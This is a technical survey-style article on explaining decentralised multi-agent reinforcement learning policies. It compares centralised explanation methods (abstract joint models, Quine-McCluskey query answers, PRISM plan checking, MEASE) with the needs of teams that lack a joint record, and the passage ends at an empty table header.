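# Explaining decentralised reinforcement learning agents under uncertainty, compared with centralised explanation methods

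## Decentralised teams and what it means to explain one

In decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents, such as robots or vehicles, shares an environment, and each agent acts only on what it can observe itself. Explaining such a team means giving a person a true and usable account of what the agents do, with whom, in what order and why. This is harder than explaining a single agent. It is also harder than explaining a team that one controller runs, because each agent logs only its own actions and no central log puts those actions in order.

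Research on explaining decentralised teams is recent. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) believe their method, presented in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, is the first to both summarise decentralised policies and answer questions about them. Most earlier work on explaining teams assumed central control, or at least a joint record, meaning a log of all agents' states and actions aligned step by step on one clock.

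### From one agent to a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, picks an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over a run (one execution from start to finish, also called an episode). A policy can be deterministic, giving one action for each state, or stochastic, giving each action a probability, so that the same agent may act differently in the same state on two occasions. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. When there are too many states to list, neural networks replace tables for both policies and value functions (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Explanation is needed because nobody can tell from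 a network's weights why the agent chose an action.

In a decentralised team, each agent has a local policy, a trained rule that picks its actions from its own observations. A joint policy is a single rule that maps the combined states of all agents to their combined actions. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) sets out to explain this kind of policy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) instead uses "joint policy" for the set of local policies. Here the term always means the single rule.

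The difference shows in the mathematics. Write hᵢ for the history of agent i, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The probability that a decentralised team takes the actions a₁ to aₙ is then a product:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Each factor contains only one agent's history, so robot 1 can wait for robot 2 only if something robot 1 observes indicates when to stop. A joint policy does not have this restriction because it can use both robots' histories.

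### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a cooperative team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's version it has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set S of states of the world, with a probability distribution over the starting state;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions (one action from every agent makes up a joint action a);
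- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives one number for the whole team;
- for each agent i, a set Oᵢ of observations;
- an observation function O(a, s′, o), the probability that the agents receive the observations o after joint action a has led to state s′;
- a horizon H, the number of steps in a run, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (most models need only one of the two).

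At each step, every agent simultaneously chooses an action based on its own history. The environment then moves to a new state according to T, the team receives the reward R, and each agent receives an observation according to O. Each agent adds its own action and observation to its history before the next step. No agent sees the state itself or the other agents' observations.

That last feature makes the model hard. A single agent with a partial view can compress its history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a team generally has no common estimate of this kind, since each agent receives different information and cannot work out what the others will do. The agents' policies therefore generally depend on their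 histories, and the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. For two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, Amato's counting formula gives each agent 128 deterministic policies over three steps, and the pair 16,384 combinations. A fourth step raises the number of combinations to about 1.07 billion.

The lack of a common estimate matters more for explaining the team than the arithmetic does. An explanation such as "the team turned left because it believed the victim was there" refers to a belief that did not exist, because each agent had only its own partial estimate, and these estimates may have conflicted.

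The model fits the teams in the literature only roughly. It assumes one shared reward, but some of the algorithms and test problems described below reward each agent separately. It also moves all agents forward on one clock, while Boggess and colleagues (2026) assume that agents act asynchronously without a global clock.

The label "Dec-POMDP" also does not prove that trained agents use their histories. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited standard trained policies in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. Only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for high returns, and in over half of the scenarios, policies that react only to the current observation did as well as policies with memory. The percentages do not carry over to the work on decentralised explanation, because none of its four test worlds was among the scenarios audited.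 An explainer should still check that a robot's policy depends on its history before writing that the robot turned back "because it had seen the fire earlier".

### Who sees what, in training and in action

Researchers sort multi-agent algorithms by the information available at two moments, while the agents learn and while they act.

| | Information in training | Information in execution | Example |
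|---|---|---|---|
| CTCE: centralised training and execution | All agents' | All agents' | Multi-Agent Transformer |
| CTDE: centralised training, decentralised execution | Shared between agents | Each agent's own | Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) |
| DTDE: decentralised training and execution | Each agent's own | Each agent's own | Independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C) |

The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen and colleagues published in 2022, is a CTCE algorithm. As Amato describes it, one part of the network takes all agents' observations as input, and another part outputs their actions one agent at a time, each conditioned on the actions already chosen. With four robots that have four actions each, choosing in sequence means comparing 16 options instead of 256 joint actions. But each action depends on every agent's observations, so the team cannot run without a central computer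 or constant communication. People often classify the algorithm as CTDE anyway, as Amato notes, so an algorithm's label is poor evidence of what its policies take as input.

CTDE is the most common arrangement in cooperative work. It typically uses a centralised critic, which estimates value during training from the states and actions of all agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this critic is removed or ignored when the trained team acts. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and counts any method that learns with information or coordination that will be absent in execution.

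SEAC belongs to CTDE only in this broad sense, because it has no centralised critic. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent two networks of its own: an actor, which is the local policy, and a critic, which estimates value from that agent's observations. After each step the algorithm computes

r + γV(o′) − V(o)

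where r is the reward, V the critic's estimate, o the old observation and o′ the new one. A positive result means that the step went better than the critic's estimate, and the update makes the action more likely. So far this is ordinary actor-critic learning. SEAC then repeats the calculation for agent i on the experience of every other agent k, and multiplies each term by πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ). This ratio corrects for the fact that agent k's policy, and not agent i's, picked the action.

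In the hardest warehouse task that Christianos and colleagues tried, sharing experience through SEAC led to final returns about 70% higher than independent learning, and about 160% higher than a single network that all agents shared. They also found that most of the correcting ratios stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, which indicates that the agents had learned similar but not identical policies. Each robot's policy therefore needs its own explanation, even when the robots learned from the same pool of experience.

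IA2C drops the sharing. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, describe it as an actor and a critic for each agent, both conditioned on that agent's local observations, actions and rewards. The other agents count as part of the environment. This makes few assumptions, but learning can suffer. Boggess and colleagues could not get IA2C to converge in their largest foraging and warehouse problems, and report results for smaller ones instead. (Strict decentralisation is also rarer than it looks. Independent learners often share network weights in practice, and Amato counts that as CTDE.)

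Training with either SEAC or IA2C produces one local policy per agent and no component that covers the whole team.

### Why teams are decentralised in practice

If a central controller makes explanation easier, why not install one? Often it is impossible or too expensive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, give sensor networks and intelligent transport systems as cases where a central controller "simply does not exist" or would be costly to install. Even where one exists, it has to exchange messages with every agent, so the communication load piles up at a single point. That limits how far the team can grow and makes it more vulnerable to attack. (The agents that Zhang and colleagues study do pass messages to their neighbours. Amato would call them "networked" and keeps the word "decentralised" for agents that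 do not.)

Central control can also become computationally intractable, even with perfect communication, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These reasons mostly concern execution, and many teams still train in a simulator where everything is visible. However, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that the infrastructure for central training may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy is critical. Agents that have to learn during deployment, without any earlier training phase, must use DTDE.

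### What people want explained

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain: the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) instead divides the field into explanations of behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (what follows from it, such as the expected return) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). Separating behaviour from outcomes is especially useful with teams. A robot can act sensibly on what it saw, and the run can still fail because of something another robot did out of its sight.

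Work on explaining teams mostly uses two forms of explanation, policy summaries and query answers. A policy summary briefly describes what the team usually does, who does it and in what order. For a rescue team, it might read, "A drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots then clear the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire last." A query answer responds to a specific question. Boggess and colleagues handle questions about when certain agents complete a task, why they do not complete it under given conditions, and what the agents do after the task.

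Both are usually post-hoc, meaning that they explain the policies after training, without changing them. They draw on the policies' observed behaviour or on a simpler model that imitates them. The alternative is to train a policy that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque one.

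A readable policy is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree, whereas an after-the-fact explanation can be wrong about the policy it describes. This advantage is smaller for teams. Four readable decision trees show what each robot does with each observation, but not what happens when the four run together or which robot usually does what. Designing policies to be readable also does not help an operator whose team is already trained and in use.

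Different readers need different things from an explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) names developers, who need explanations for verification and debugging, and domain experts, who are less likely to trust an opaque system. It adds that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may require explanations for fairness. It also notes that most methods give low-level detail suited to developers, while non-experts need high-level explanations they can act on. Boggess and colleagues (2026) have such a non-expert in mind, an operator in the field who works alongside rescue robots and must decide which tasks are urgent and where to send resources. Boggess and colleagues (2022) also mention people who rearrange their own work around the order in which the robots do theirs. For these people, a summary that gives a false order is worse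 than one that marks the order as unknown.

### Four test worlds

The evidence on explaining decentralised teams comes from four simulated worlds, all of them grids.

In search and rescue, drones and ground robots rescue victims, fight fires and remove obstacles. On the 2022 example map, rescuing the victim takes one drone and one ground robot, and removing the obstacle takes two ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire alone, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it, so the map partly determines the order of the tasks.

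In level-based foraging, every agent and food item has a level. Agents next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent can collect a level-3 item together. In the version that Christianos and colleagues describe, the agents that collect an item split the reward in proportion to their levels. Agents can therefore receive different rewards, whereas in a Dec-POMDP they all receive the same one.

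In the multi-robot warehouse, robots carry requested shelves to a goal and then have to find an empty place to put them back. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, and the simulator then requests another shelf at random. The rules allow one robot to complete a delivery alone.

Of the four, Pressure plate has the strictest cooperation requirement. *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a series of rooms, each with a plate and a closed doorway. Every agent has one plate that only it can activate, and it must stay on that plate so that the others can enter the next room, which leaves one fewer agent to continue each time.

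How far the agents see depends on the experiment. Boggess and colleagues, in 2026, let them see up to four cells in each direction in pressure plate and one cell in the other worlds. Christianos and colleagues let their foraging agents see the entire map. Two papers that report on "level-based foraging" can therefore be studying problems that differ in how much the agents see, which is the difference that matters here. Even the largest cases in the 2026 work are small and simple, with 9 agents and 7 tasks in search and rescue, 9 and 9 in foraging, 4 and 19 in the warehouse, and 7 and 6 in pressure plate. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms known for top results on popular team games may do worse than standard baselines on fully cooperative tasks, so even for training methods, success in one kind of world is weak evidence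 about another.

### Four robots and their logs

A small example makes the explainer's starting point concrete. Four robots complete one run, and each keeps its own log of states, actions and rewards. From each log the explainer extracts a task sequence, the ordered list of tasks that one agent completed in that run. Boggess and colleagues infer completed tasks from reward signals and changes of state. (Engineers should plan for this. Agents do not need rewards in order to act, as Amato notes, so a deployed system may never record them.) The four task sequences are:

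- Robot 1: A, D
- Robot 2: A, C
- Robot 3: B, E
- Robot 4: C, E

If a task appears on two robots' lists, they did it together. Robots 1 and 2 did A together, robots 2 and 4 did C, and robots 3 and 4 did E. Robot 3 did B alone, and robot 1 did D alone. Partners in a joint task finish it at the same moment, which Boggess and colleagues also assume. The logs contain no shared timestamps.

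## How centralised methods explain a team from a joint record

A joint record would put the four robots' run in one table with a row for each time step, so anyone could tell whether B came before A by comparing row numbers. The methods in this section all start from such a table.

Two centralised methods are the direct forerunners of today's work on decentralised teams. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues published a method that summarises what a team does and answers questions about it. A year later, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) extended it to questions about sequences of tasks in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, classes both as work on centralised teams, whose agents share one joint policy.

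The label "centralised" is slightly misleading, because the experiments of 2022 and 2023 used SEAC, which trains one local policy per agent. Boggess and colleagues used SEAC again in 2026 to produce decentralised teams. The earlier work differed in its record, because the simulator logged all agents on one clock and the method treated the log as the output of a single joint policy. An engineer with decentralised policies can therefore still use these methods on simulated runs, if the simulator keeps a joint record and the team behaves in the field as it does in the simulator.

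### Building the abstract joint model

There are too many joint states to explain one by one, so the 2022 method first simplifies them. The user supplies a list of Boolean features, each a true-or-false statement about one agent. In the main example, a drone (UAV) and two ground robots (UGV1 and UGV2) have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Each task has two features, one for detecting it and one for completing it, and an agent can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell. The six features reduce each agent's state to six bits, so the joint state of the three agents becomes 18 bits. The method discards everything else about the state, so later answers can mention a robot's position or battery only if the user defined a feature for it.

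The trained team then runs in the simulator, which produces samples of the form (x, a, x′): a joint state, the joint action taken there and the joint state that followed. The method replaces x and x′ with their bit strings s and s′ and counts how often each combination occurs:

T(s, a, s′) = (number of samples with s, a and s′) / (number of samples that start in s)

The result is the abstract joint model, a multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP) consisting of the joint abstract states, the joint actions and the transition probabilities T. This step requires the joint record, in which each sample contains the states and actions of all agents at the same moment. It can't be applied to separate logs without a shared clock, because they contain no x to convert.

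(The denominator deserves attention from anyone who implements this. Boggess and colleagues write only that they compute T by frequency counting, and the 2023 paper defines T as a distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. With that definition, an action that the team takes once in a hundred visits, but that always has the same result, gets probability 1. A path made of such rare actions could then pass for the team's most probable behaviour. Dividing by all visits to s avoids this.)

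Eighteen bits allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 joint states, but the trained team reached only 63 of them, connected by 577 transitions. The method is practical because the team reaches so few states. This is due to the policy as much as the features, since a trained team tends to repeat its behaviour.

Boggess and colleagues call the model sound because every transition in it corresponds to at least one sampled decision. This guarantee does not extend to whole paths, because a path through the model can join the beginning of one run to the end of another.

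### The most probable path and the task chart

The full set of 577 transitions is too many for a reader to take in, so the summary shows only the most probable path from the starting state to a state in which all tasks are complete. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, adds lengths instead of multiplying probabilities. Boggess and colleagues therefore give each transition the length −log T(s, a, s′). Logarithms turn products into sums, and the minus sign makes likely transitions short, so the shortest route is the most probable path.

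Suppose the team moves from the start to state X with probability 0.6 and to state Y with probability 0.4. Two routes lead from X to the goal, each with probability 0.5. From Y, one route has probability 0.9 and another 0.1. The best path through Y has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and each path through X has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With negative natural logarithms as lengths, the best path through Y has length 0.916 + 0.105 ≈ 1.022, and each path through X has length 0.511 + 0.693 = 1.204. Dijkstra's algorithm therefore picks the path through Y, even though the team's most likely first move is to X.

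If each path has its own order of tasks, 64% of runs differ from the resulting chart. Suppose instead the two paths through X differ only in the route one robot takes, and in both the team rescues the victim before it removes the obstacle. That order then occurs in 60% of runs, but the chart shows the order from the path through Y, because the method computes the most probable path rather than the most probable order of tasks.

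The gap grows with the length of the run. In search and rescue with four robots, the most probable path had 23 states. If each of its 22 transitions had a probability of 0.9, the whole path would have a probability of about 10%. The algorithm already computes the path's probability, so it could be printed next to the chart without extra computation.

To draw the chart, the method goes through the states on the path and notes which agents complete a task in each. It drops the states in which nobody completes anything. Each remaining state becomes a column, and each agent has a row. In the example, eight states shrink to three columns:

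| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | Victim | | Fire |
| UGV1 | | Obstacle | |
| UGV2 | Victim | Obstacle | |

The chart uses the shared clock to identify partners and order the columns. Agents count as partners if they complete the same task at the same step, when each receives part of the reward. Such a chart always puts one column before another, even when the two tasks are unrelated and their order on this path was accidental.

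### Answering "when" questions

The chart gives no reasons, so Boggess and colleagues added answers to three kinds of question. A "when" question, such as "When does the UAV rescue the victim?", asks for the conditions under which an agent takes an action. To answer it, the method divides the states of the abstract joint model into targets, where the team sometimes takes a joint action that includes the UAV's rescue, and non-targets, which are all the other states. (This rule comes from the paper's text. The printed pseudocode, followed literally, would put a state into both groups if the team sometimes rescues there and sometimes does not.) The method then looks for the shortest description that fits the targets and excludes the non-targets, and puts it into a sentence template.

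The Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds that description. In the course handout *The Quine-McCluskey Method*, Nowick (2016) calls it an exact algorithm, meaning that it returns a formula of minimum length. For example, three features could record whether the UAV, UGV1 and UGV2, in that order, detect the victim, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In this example, the rescue happens only for the combinations 110, 101 and 111.

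The algorithm first merges combinations that differ in exactly one position, because that position makes no difference to the result. It merges 110 with 111 to get 11–, and 101 with 111 to get 1–1. These terms can't be merged further, so it then picks the fewest that cover all the targets. It needs both, since only 11– covers 110 and only 1–1 covers 101. Together they mean that the UAV rescues the victim when it and at least one of UGV1 and UGV2 detect the victim. Boggess and colleagues give the same answer for this example, which is theirs.

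*Quine-McCluskey Method*, a set of teaching notes, gives the usual rule for combinations that never occur in the samples, which is to treat them as targets when merging and ignore them when choosing which terms to keep. Suppose that in all the samples the UAV never detected the victim without a ground robot nearby, so 100 never occurred. The algorithm can then merge 100, 101, 110 and 111 into 1––, and the answer becomes "The UAV rescues the victim when it detects the victim." This sentence fits every sample but omits the UAV's need for a partner. The 2022 method passes on only the observed targets and non-targets, so it presumably has this weakness.

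A joint record is essential here too, because the combination 110 means that the UAV and UGV1 detected the victim at the same time step, and no single robot's log contains that fact.

### Relevance filters

The method gave poor answers when applied to all features of all agents. For the question about the UAV, it produced two alternatives: the UAV detects the victim and UGV1 does not detect the fire, or the UAV detects the victim and UGV1 does not detect the obstacle. Together these exclude only the case in which UGV1 detects both the fire and the obstacle, so a reader learns nothing about the need for a ground robot.

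Boggess and colleagues therefore added relevance filters, which use knowledge about the tasks to limit the search to relevant agents, features and joint actions. For the rescue, the relevant agents are the UAV and both ground robots. The relevant features are detecting the victim and completing the rescue, so the filters ignore everything about the fire and the obstacle. The relevant joint actions are those in which the UAV and at least one ground robot carry out the rescue together, and only states with such an action count as targets.

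The filters also save a great deal of time. In the worst case, Quine-McCluskey's running time grows roughly as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of true-or-false variables. Three agents with six features each have 18 variables, and 3¹⁸ is about 387 million. If the filters leave two features per agent, there are six variables, and 3⁶ is 729.

However, part of the answer now comes from the person who wrote the filters. If the UAV often attempts the rescue alone and fails, the filtered method counts those states as non-targets and leaves the attempts out of the answer. The omission is harmless for an operator who wants to know how a rescue works, but a developer looking for a fault in the policy may need to see those failures.

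### "Why not" and "what" questions

For a question such as "Why don't UGV1 and UGV2 remove the obstacle in this state?", the method treats the state in question as the only target and the states in which the robots do remove the obstacle as non-targets. Quine-McCluskey then finds what distinguishes the target from the non-targets. Without filters, the answer was that UGV1 does not detect the obstacle, and with filters, it was that neither robot detects it. Both answers describe a difference between this state and the successful ones. The template introduces this difference with "because", but the method does not test whether the robots would remove the obstacle if the difference disappeared.

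To answer a "what" question, such as "What does the UAV do when it detects the victim?", the method finds the joint states that meet the condition and collects the actions the UAV takes there, without needing Quine-McCluskey. It can list all of these actions (rescue, move or wait), or keep only those relevant to the condition and report the most frequent. With this filtering, the answer is that the UAV is most likely to rescue the victim. "Most likely" here compares only the actions that pass the filter, so if rescuing is the only one that passes, the answer is the same however often the UAV moves away.

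### Run times in 2022

Boggess and colleagues ran the method on a laptop in three of the four test worlds, with up to 19 agents. Every summary took less than a second. The table gives the size of each model and the time to answer one "when" question and one "why not" question, with and without filters.

| World and agents | States | Transitions | "When", no filters | "When", filters | "Why not", no filters | "Why not", filters |
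|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 | 63 | 577 | 72 ms | 1.2 ms | 87 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Search and rescue, 4 | 732 | 5,048 | over 1 hour | 31 ms | over 1 hour | 15 ms |
| Search and rescue, 5 | 839 | 4,985 | over 1 hour | 74 ms | over 1 hour | 23 ms |
| Warehouse, 2 | 8 | 62 | 2.6 ms | 2.7 ms | 2.0 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Warehouse, 4 | 16 | 387 | 3.3 s | 83 ms | 23 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Warehouse, 19 | 114 | 1,500 | over 1 hour | 3.9 s | over 1 hour | 57 ms |
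| Foraging, 2 | 5 | 13 | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Foraging, 4 | 15 | 355 | 3.6 s | 1.4 ms | 3.7 s | 1.6 ms |
| Foraging, 9 | 482 | 5,841 | over 1 hour | 200 ms | over 1 hour | 101 ms |

Boggess and colleagues stopped each calculation after one hour. Their results show that the unfiltered method failed with four agents in search and rescue, although they write that it failed with more than four. Answering "what" questions took at most 25 milliseconds with or without filters.

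The size of the abstract model depends more on the features and the variety of the team's behaviour than on the number of agents. The model for 19 warehouse robots had 114 states, while the one for five search-and-rescue robots had 839. More detailed answers require more features and a larger model.

In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) independently assessed the 2022 method. They point out that its answers seem to explain one run but describe likely paths. An investigator asking why the robots failed on a particular day would learn only how the team usually behaves. They also conclude that users can rely on the answers because they come directly from the part of the system that generates the behaviour. This seems too generous, because the answers come from a model of counted samples and hand-picked features, and they themselves recommend checking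 any such stand-in against the original system.

### Questions about a sequence of tasks

The 2022 method could not handle a question about several tasks in a row, such as why robots I and II do not clear the obstacle first and then leave the fire to robot II. The 2023 extension checks whether the team could follow the plan in the question and, if not, gives the reason for each failure.

The abstract joint model is simpler this time because its features record only which tasks each agent has completed. With three robots, the state has one group of digits per robot, and the digits in each group stand for fire, obstacle and victim, in that order. The starting state is (000, 000, 000). After robots II and III have fought the fire, the state is (000, 100, 100). After robots I and II have removed the obstacle, it is (010, 110, 100). The method identifies who completed a task by checking which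 agents received a positive reward at that step, so it needs every agent's rewards and a shared clock.

The question becomes a formula in PCTL*, a logic for statements about what may happen over time and with what probability:

φ = P>0 [ ◇( τ₁ ∧ ◇( τ₂ ∧ ◇ … ) ) ]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are tasks with the robots that are to do them, ∧ means "and", ◇ means "eventually", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". The formula is true if at least one path through the model contains τ₁ and then τ₂. Tasks that the question leaves out may happen at any point. (In standard temporal logic "eventually" includes the present moment, so two tasks completed at the same step also satisfy the formula.)

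The program PRISM then searches the model exhaustively for a path that makes the formula true, a technique called probabilistic model checking. If it finds one, the method reports that the plan is feasible. Boggess and colleagues state that a feasible verdict is always right. Their proof is that every transition in the model comes from a sampled decision, so a path in the model must correspond to a possible run.

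The second half of that argument fails because paths can join parts of different runs. Suppose in one run the robots complete tasks A, B and C in that order, then get stuck with one of them on the wrong side of a wall. In another run, with the same robots on each task, they complete B, A, C and then D. After three tasks both runs are in the same abstract state, because the bits record which tasks each robot has completed, but not the order or the robots' positions. The model therefore contains the path A, B, C, D, which neither run followed and which the policies may never produce. An explainer can guard against this by looking for a recorded run that matches the plan and showing it with the verdict.

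If PRISM finds no path, the samples may have missed one. The method then runs the team again from promising states, which Boggess and colleagues call guided rollout. It scores each state by the number of the plan's tasks completed on the path to it, and rules out states where the path has already broken the plan. For the plan "robots II and III fight the fire, then robot II removes the obstacle", the starting state scores 0 and the state after the fire scores 1. The state in which robots I and II have removed the obstacle together scores minus infinity, because robot II was supposed to remove it alone. The method restarts the team from the highest-scoring states, breaking ties in favour of those with the fewest samples.

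This requires a simulator as well as a joint record, because a field log alone cannot restart the team. The simulator has to put every robot into a joint state recorded in an earlier run.

The experiments used ten rollouts of at most 50 steps. Boggess and colleagues claim that a plan that still has no match is infeasible "with high probability" if the rollouts are numerous and long enough. Ten may not be enough. If each rollout had a 5% chance of showing the behaviour, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten showed it.

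### Repairing a plan one failure at a time

If a plan fails, the method explains the first failure, corrects it and checks the plan again. Boggess and colleagues work through a plan in which robots I and II remove the obstacle, robot I then rescues the victim alone, and robots II and III fight the fire last.

No path in the model begins this way, so the first task has failed. The method collects the states in which any robots finish removing the obstacle and treats all other states as non-targets, including those that never occurred. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm gives a formula with four conditions: robots II and III have finished fighting the fire, and robots I and II have finished removing the obstacle. The method assumes that a robot can complete at most one task per step, so robot II, which has completed both, must have fought the fire earlier. The explanation is that the robots cannot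 remove the obstacle until they have fought the fire.

The method moves the fire to the front of the plan and checks again. The first two tasks now succeed, but the rescue fails. This time the formula contains two conditions, that robot I and robot III both complete the rescue, so the explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help. Adding robot III makes the plan feasible, and the procedure stops. If the formula offers several alternatives, the method picks the one that changes the user's plan least. If no sample contains the task, the method reports this, removes the task from the plan and continues.

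Counting unseen states as non-targets fixes the problem in the rescue example, where an unseen combination allowed the answer to leave out the UAV's partner. But it also treats missing data as evidence. In these explanations, "cannot" means only that the team never did it in the samples. The map may make the order necessary, or the policies may just happen to favour it, and the explanation is the same in both cases.

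The 2023 experiments covered all four test worlds. The table shows the largest case in each, with one feasible plan and one with three failures.

| World | Agents | Tasks | States | Feasible plan | Infeasible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Foraging | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Pressure plate | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

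Across all cases, feasible plans took between 0.8 and 24.4 seconds and infeasible ones between 2.2 and 126.8 seconds. The slowest case had the smallest model in the table. It was probably slow because its nine agents and five tasks give Quine-McCluskey 45 variables, compared with 25 for the search-and-rescue team. Two minutes is acceptable for a developer but slow for an operator during a rescue.

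In 2026, Boggess and colleagues wrote that their two earlier methods could not adequately deal with the uncertainty and limited observation in decentralised teams. User studies had favoured both methods over simpler baselines, so they were objecting to the methods' assumptions, not to the usefulness of the explanations.

### Joint actions in an episodic memory

Newer work still uses centralised records. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe *MEASE* (Multi-agent Episodic Action Sequence Explanation), a method that needs no hand-picked features or transition model. Its basic unit is an event, eₜ = (a¹ₜ, …, aᴺₜ), defined as the actions of all N agents at time step t. The method stores these events and compresses many runs into a few strategies.

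Wai and colleagues trained teams with QMIX, another algorithm that trains centrally but produces local policies. They then froze the policies and recorded 1,000 runs in each of four scenarios, two from a physics simulator and two from the strategy game StarCraft II. In Balance, one of the physics scenarios, three agents carry a ball on a shared platform.

The memory is a neural network that gives each pattern it learns a node of its own, so a person can read the patterns back out. One layer stores events. It compares each new event with the stored ones and creates a new node if none meets a similarity threshold, which Wai and colleagues set to its maximum of 1.0. The next layer stores whole runs and keeps the order of events by weakening the earlier ones each time a new one is added. If each new event weakened the earlier ones by 10%, for example, three events in a row would end up with strengths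 of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and sorting by strength would restore the order. The threshold for runs is much looser, at 0.25, so the network groups similar runs under one node.

In Balance, the 1,000 runs contained 99,964 events, which the network reduced to 3,883 distinct events and 59 stored episodes. In the simpler StarCraft scenario, in which four tanks fight their way to a target, it reduced 37,647 events to 8,012 distinct events and 48 episodes. These counts depend on the thresholds as well as on the teams, so they do not show that the Balance team has exactly 59 ways of working.

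MEASE explains a stored episode by first dividing it into intervals. The experiments used ten per episode, so a 100-step episode would have intervals of ten steps. The method averages the events in each interval, giving more weight to those that fit the interval best. It keeps only the actions that at least two agents share, and merges neighbouring intervals with the same content.

In the resulting plan, the tanks first move west, away from the enemy, then spread out to the north and south, move west again, and advance east. From step 13 they concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3, one after another. When Wai and colleagues had agents carry out this plan directly, the team won almost as often as with the original policies.

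The rule of at least two agents suits four identical tanks, but it would work badly for the rescue team because the summary leaves out the UAV's action when it fights the fire alone. The rule also misses cooperation in which partners do different things, such as one robot holding a door open while another goes through. Because the method keeps the action and the number of agents but not their names, an operator cannot tell from the summary which robot does what, although the 2022 chart does show this.

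MEASE also depends more directly on the clock than the earlier methods do. Suppose two robots each move north, north and then east. On a shared clock, their third event is (east, east). If the second robot's log runs one step late, the third event becomes (east, north), and the record no longer shows the joint move east. Averaging over a ten-step interval can hide a one-step shift, but not a shift as long as the interval.

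## Checking which assumptions hold for a decentralised team

Most methods for explaining teams start from a joint record because centralisation makes the work easier. If one joint policy controls the team, an explainer can treat all the agents as a single agent that chooses one very large action, which is how Boggess describes the centralised methods. The explainer can then use single-agent techniques with some changes. For example, Boggess and colleagues adapted their 2022 question-answering method from one that Hayes and Shah published for single agents in 2017.

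The joint record also takes almost no extra work to collect. Amato notes that centralised training typically takes place in a simulator, where central information is available. At each time step, the SEAC training loop given by Christianos and colleagues collects an observation from each agent, picks an action for each and executes all the actions together. Saving those values adds one row to the joint record.

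Many training algorithms also produce a component that estimates value for the whole team. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO as algorithms with a centralised critic, and VDN and QMIX as algorithms that combine the agents' separate values into a team value. After training, an explainer can use such a component to estimate value in any joint situation. Amato points out that a centralised critic estimates the value of the decentralised policies, so its estimates, even if inaccurate, are about the team being explained.

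A joint policy, however, usually requires constant communication between the agents. Amato counts the deterministic policies for four agents with four actions and five observations each, over ten steps. The count has about 23.5 million digits for a decentralised team, while for a central controller the number of digits is itself a 29-digit number. Almost all of the controller's policies make some agent's action depend on what another agent saw, so no set of local policies can reproduce them.

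### Training, execution and record

"Centralised" can refer to three things. Training is centralised if the agents learn with information or coordination that they will lack later. Execution is centralised if an agent's action depends on what other agents observe. The record is centralised if the explainer has the states and actions of all agents, aligned on one clock. The main experiments on explaining teams combine these three kinds of centralisation as follows.

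| Explanation method and training algorithm | Training | Execution | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
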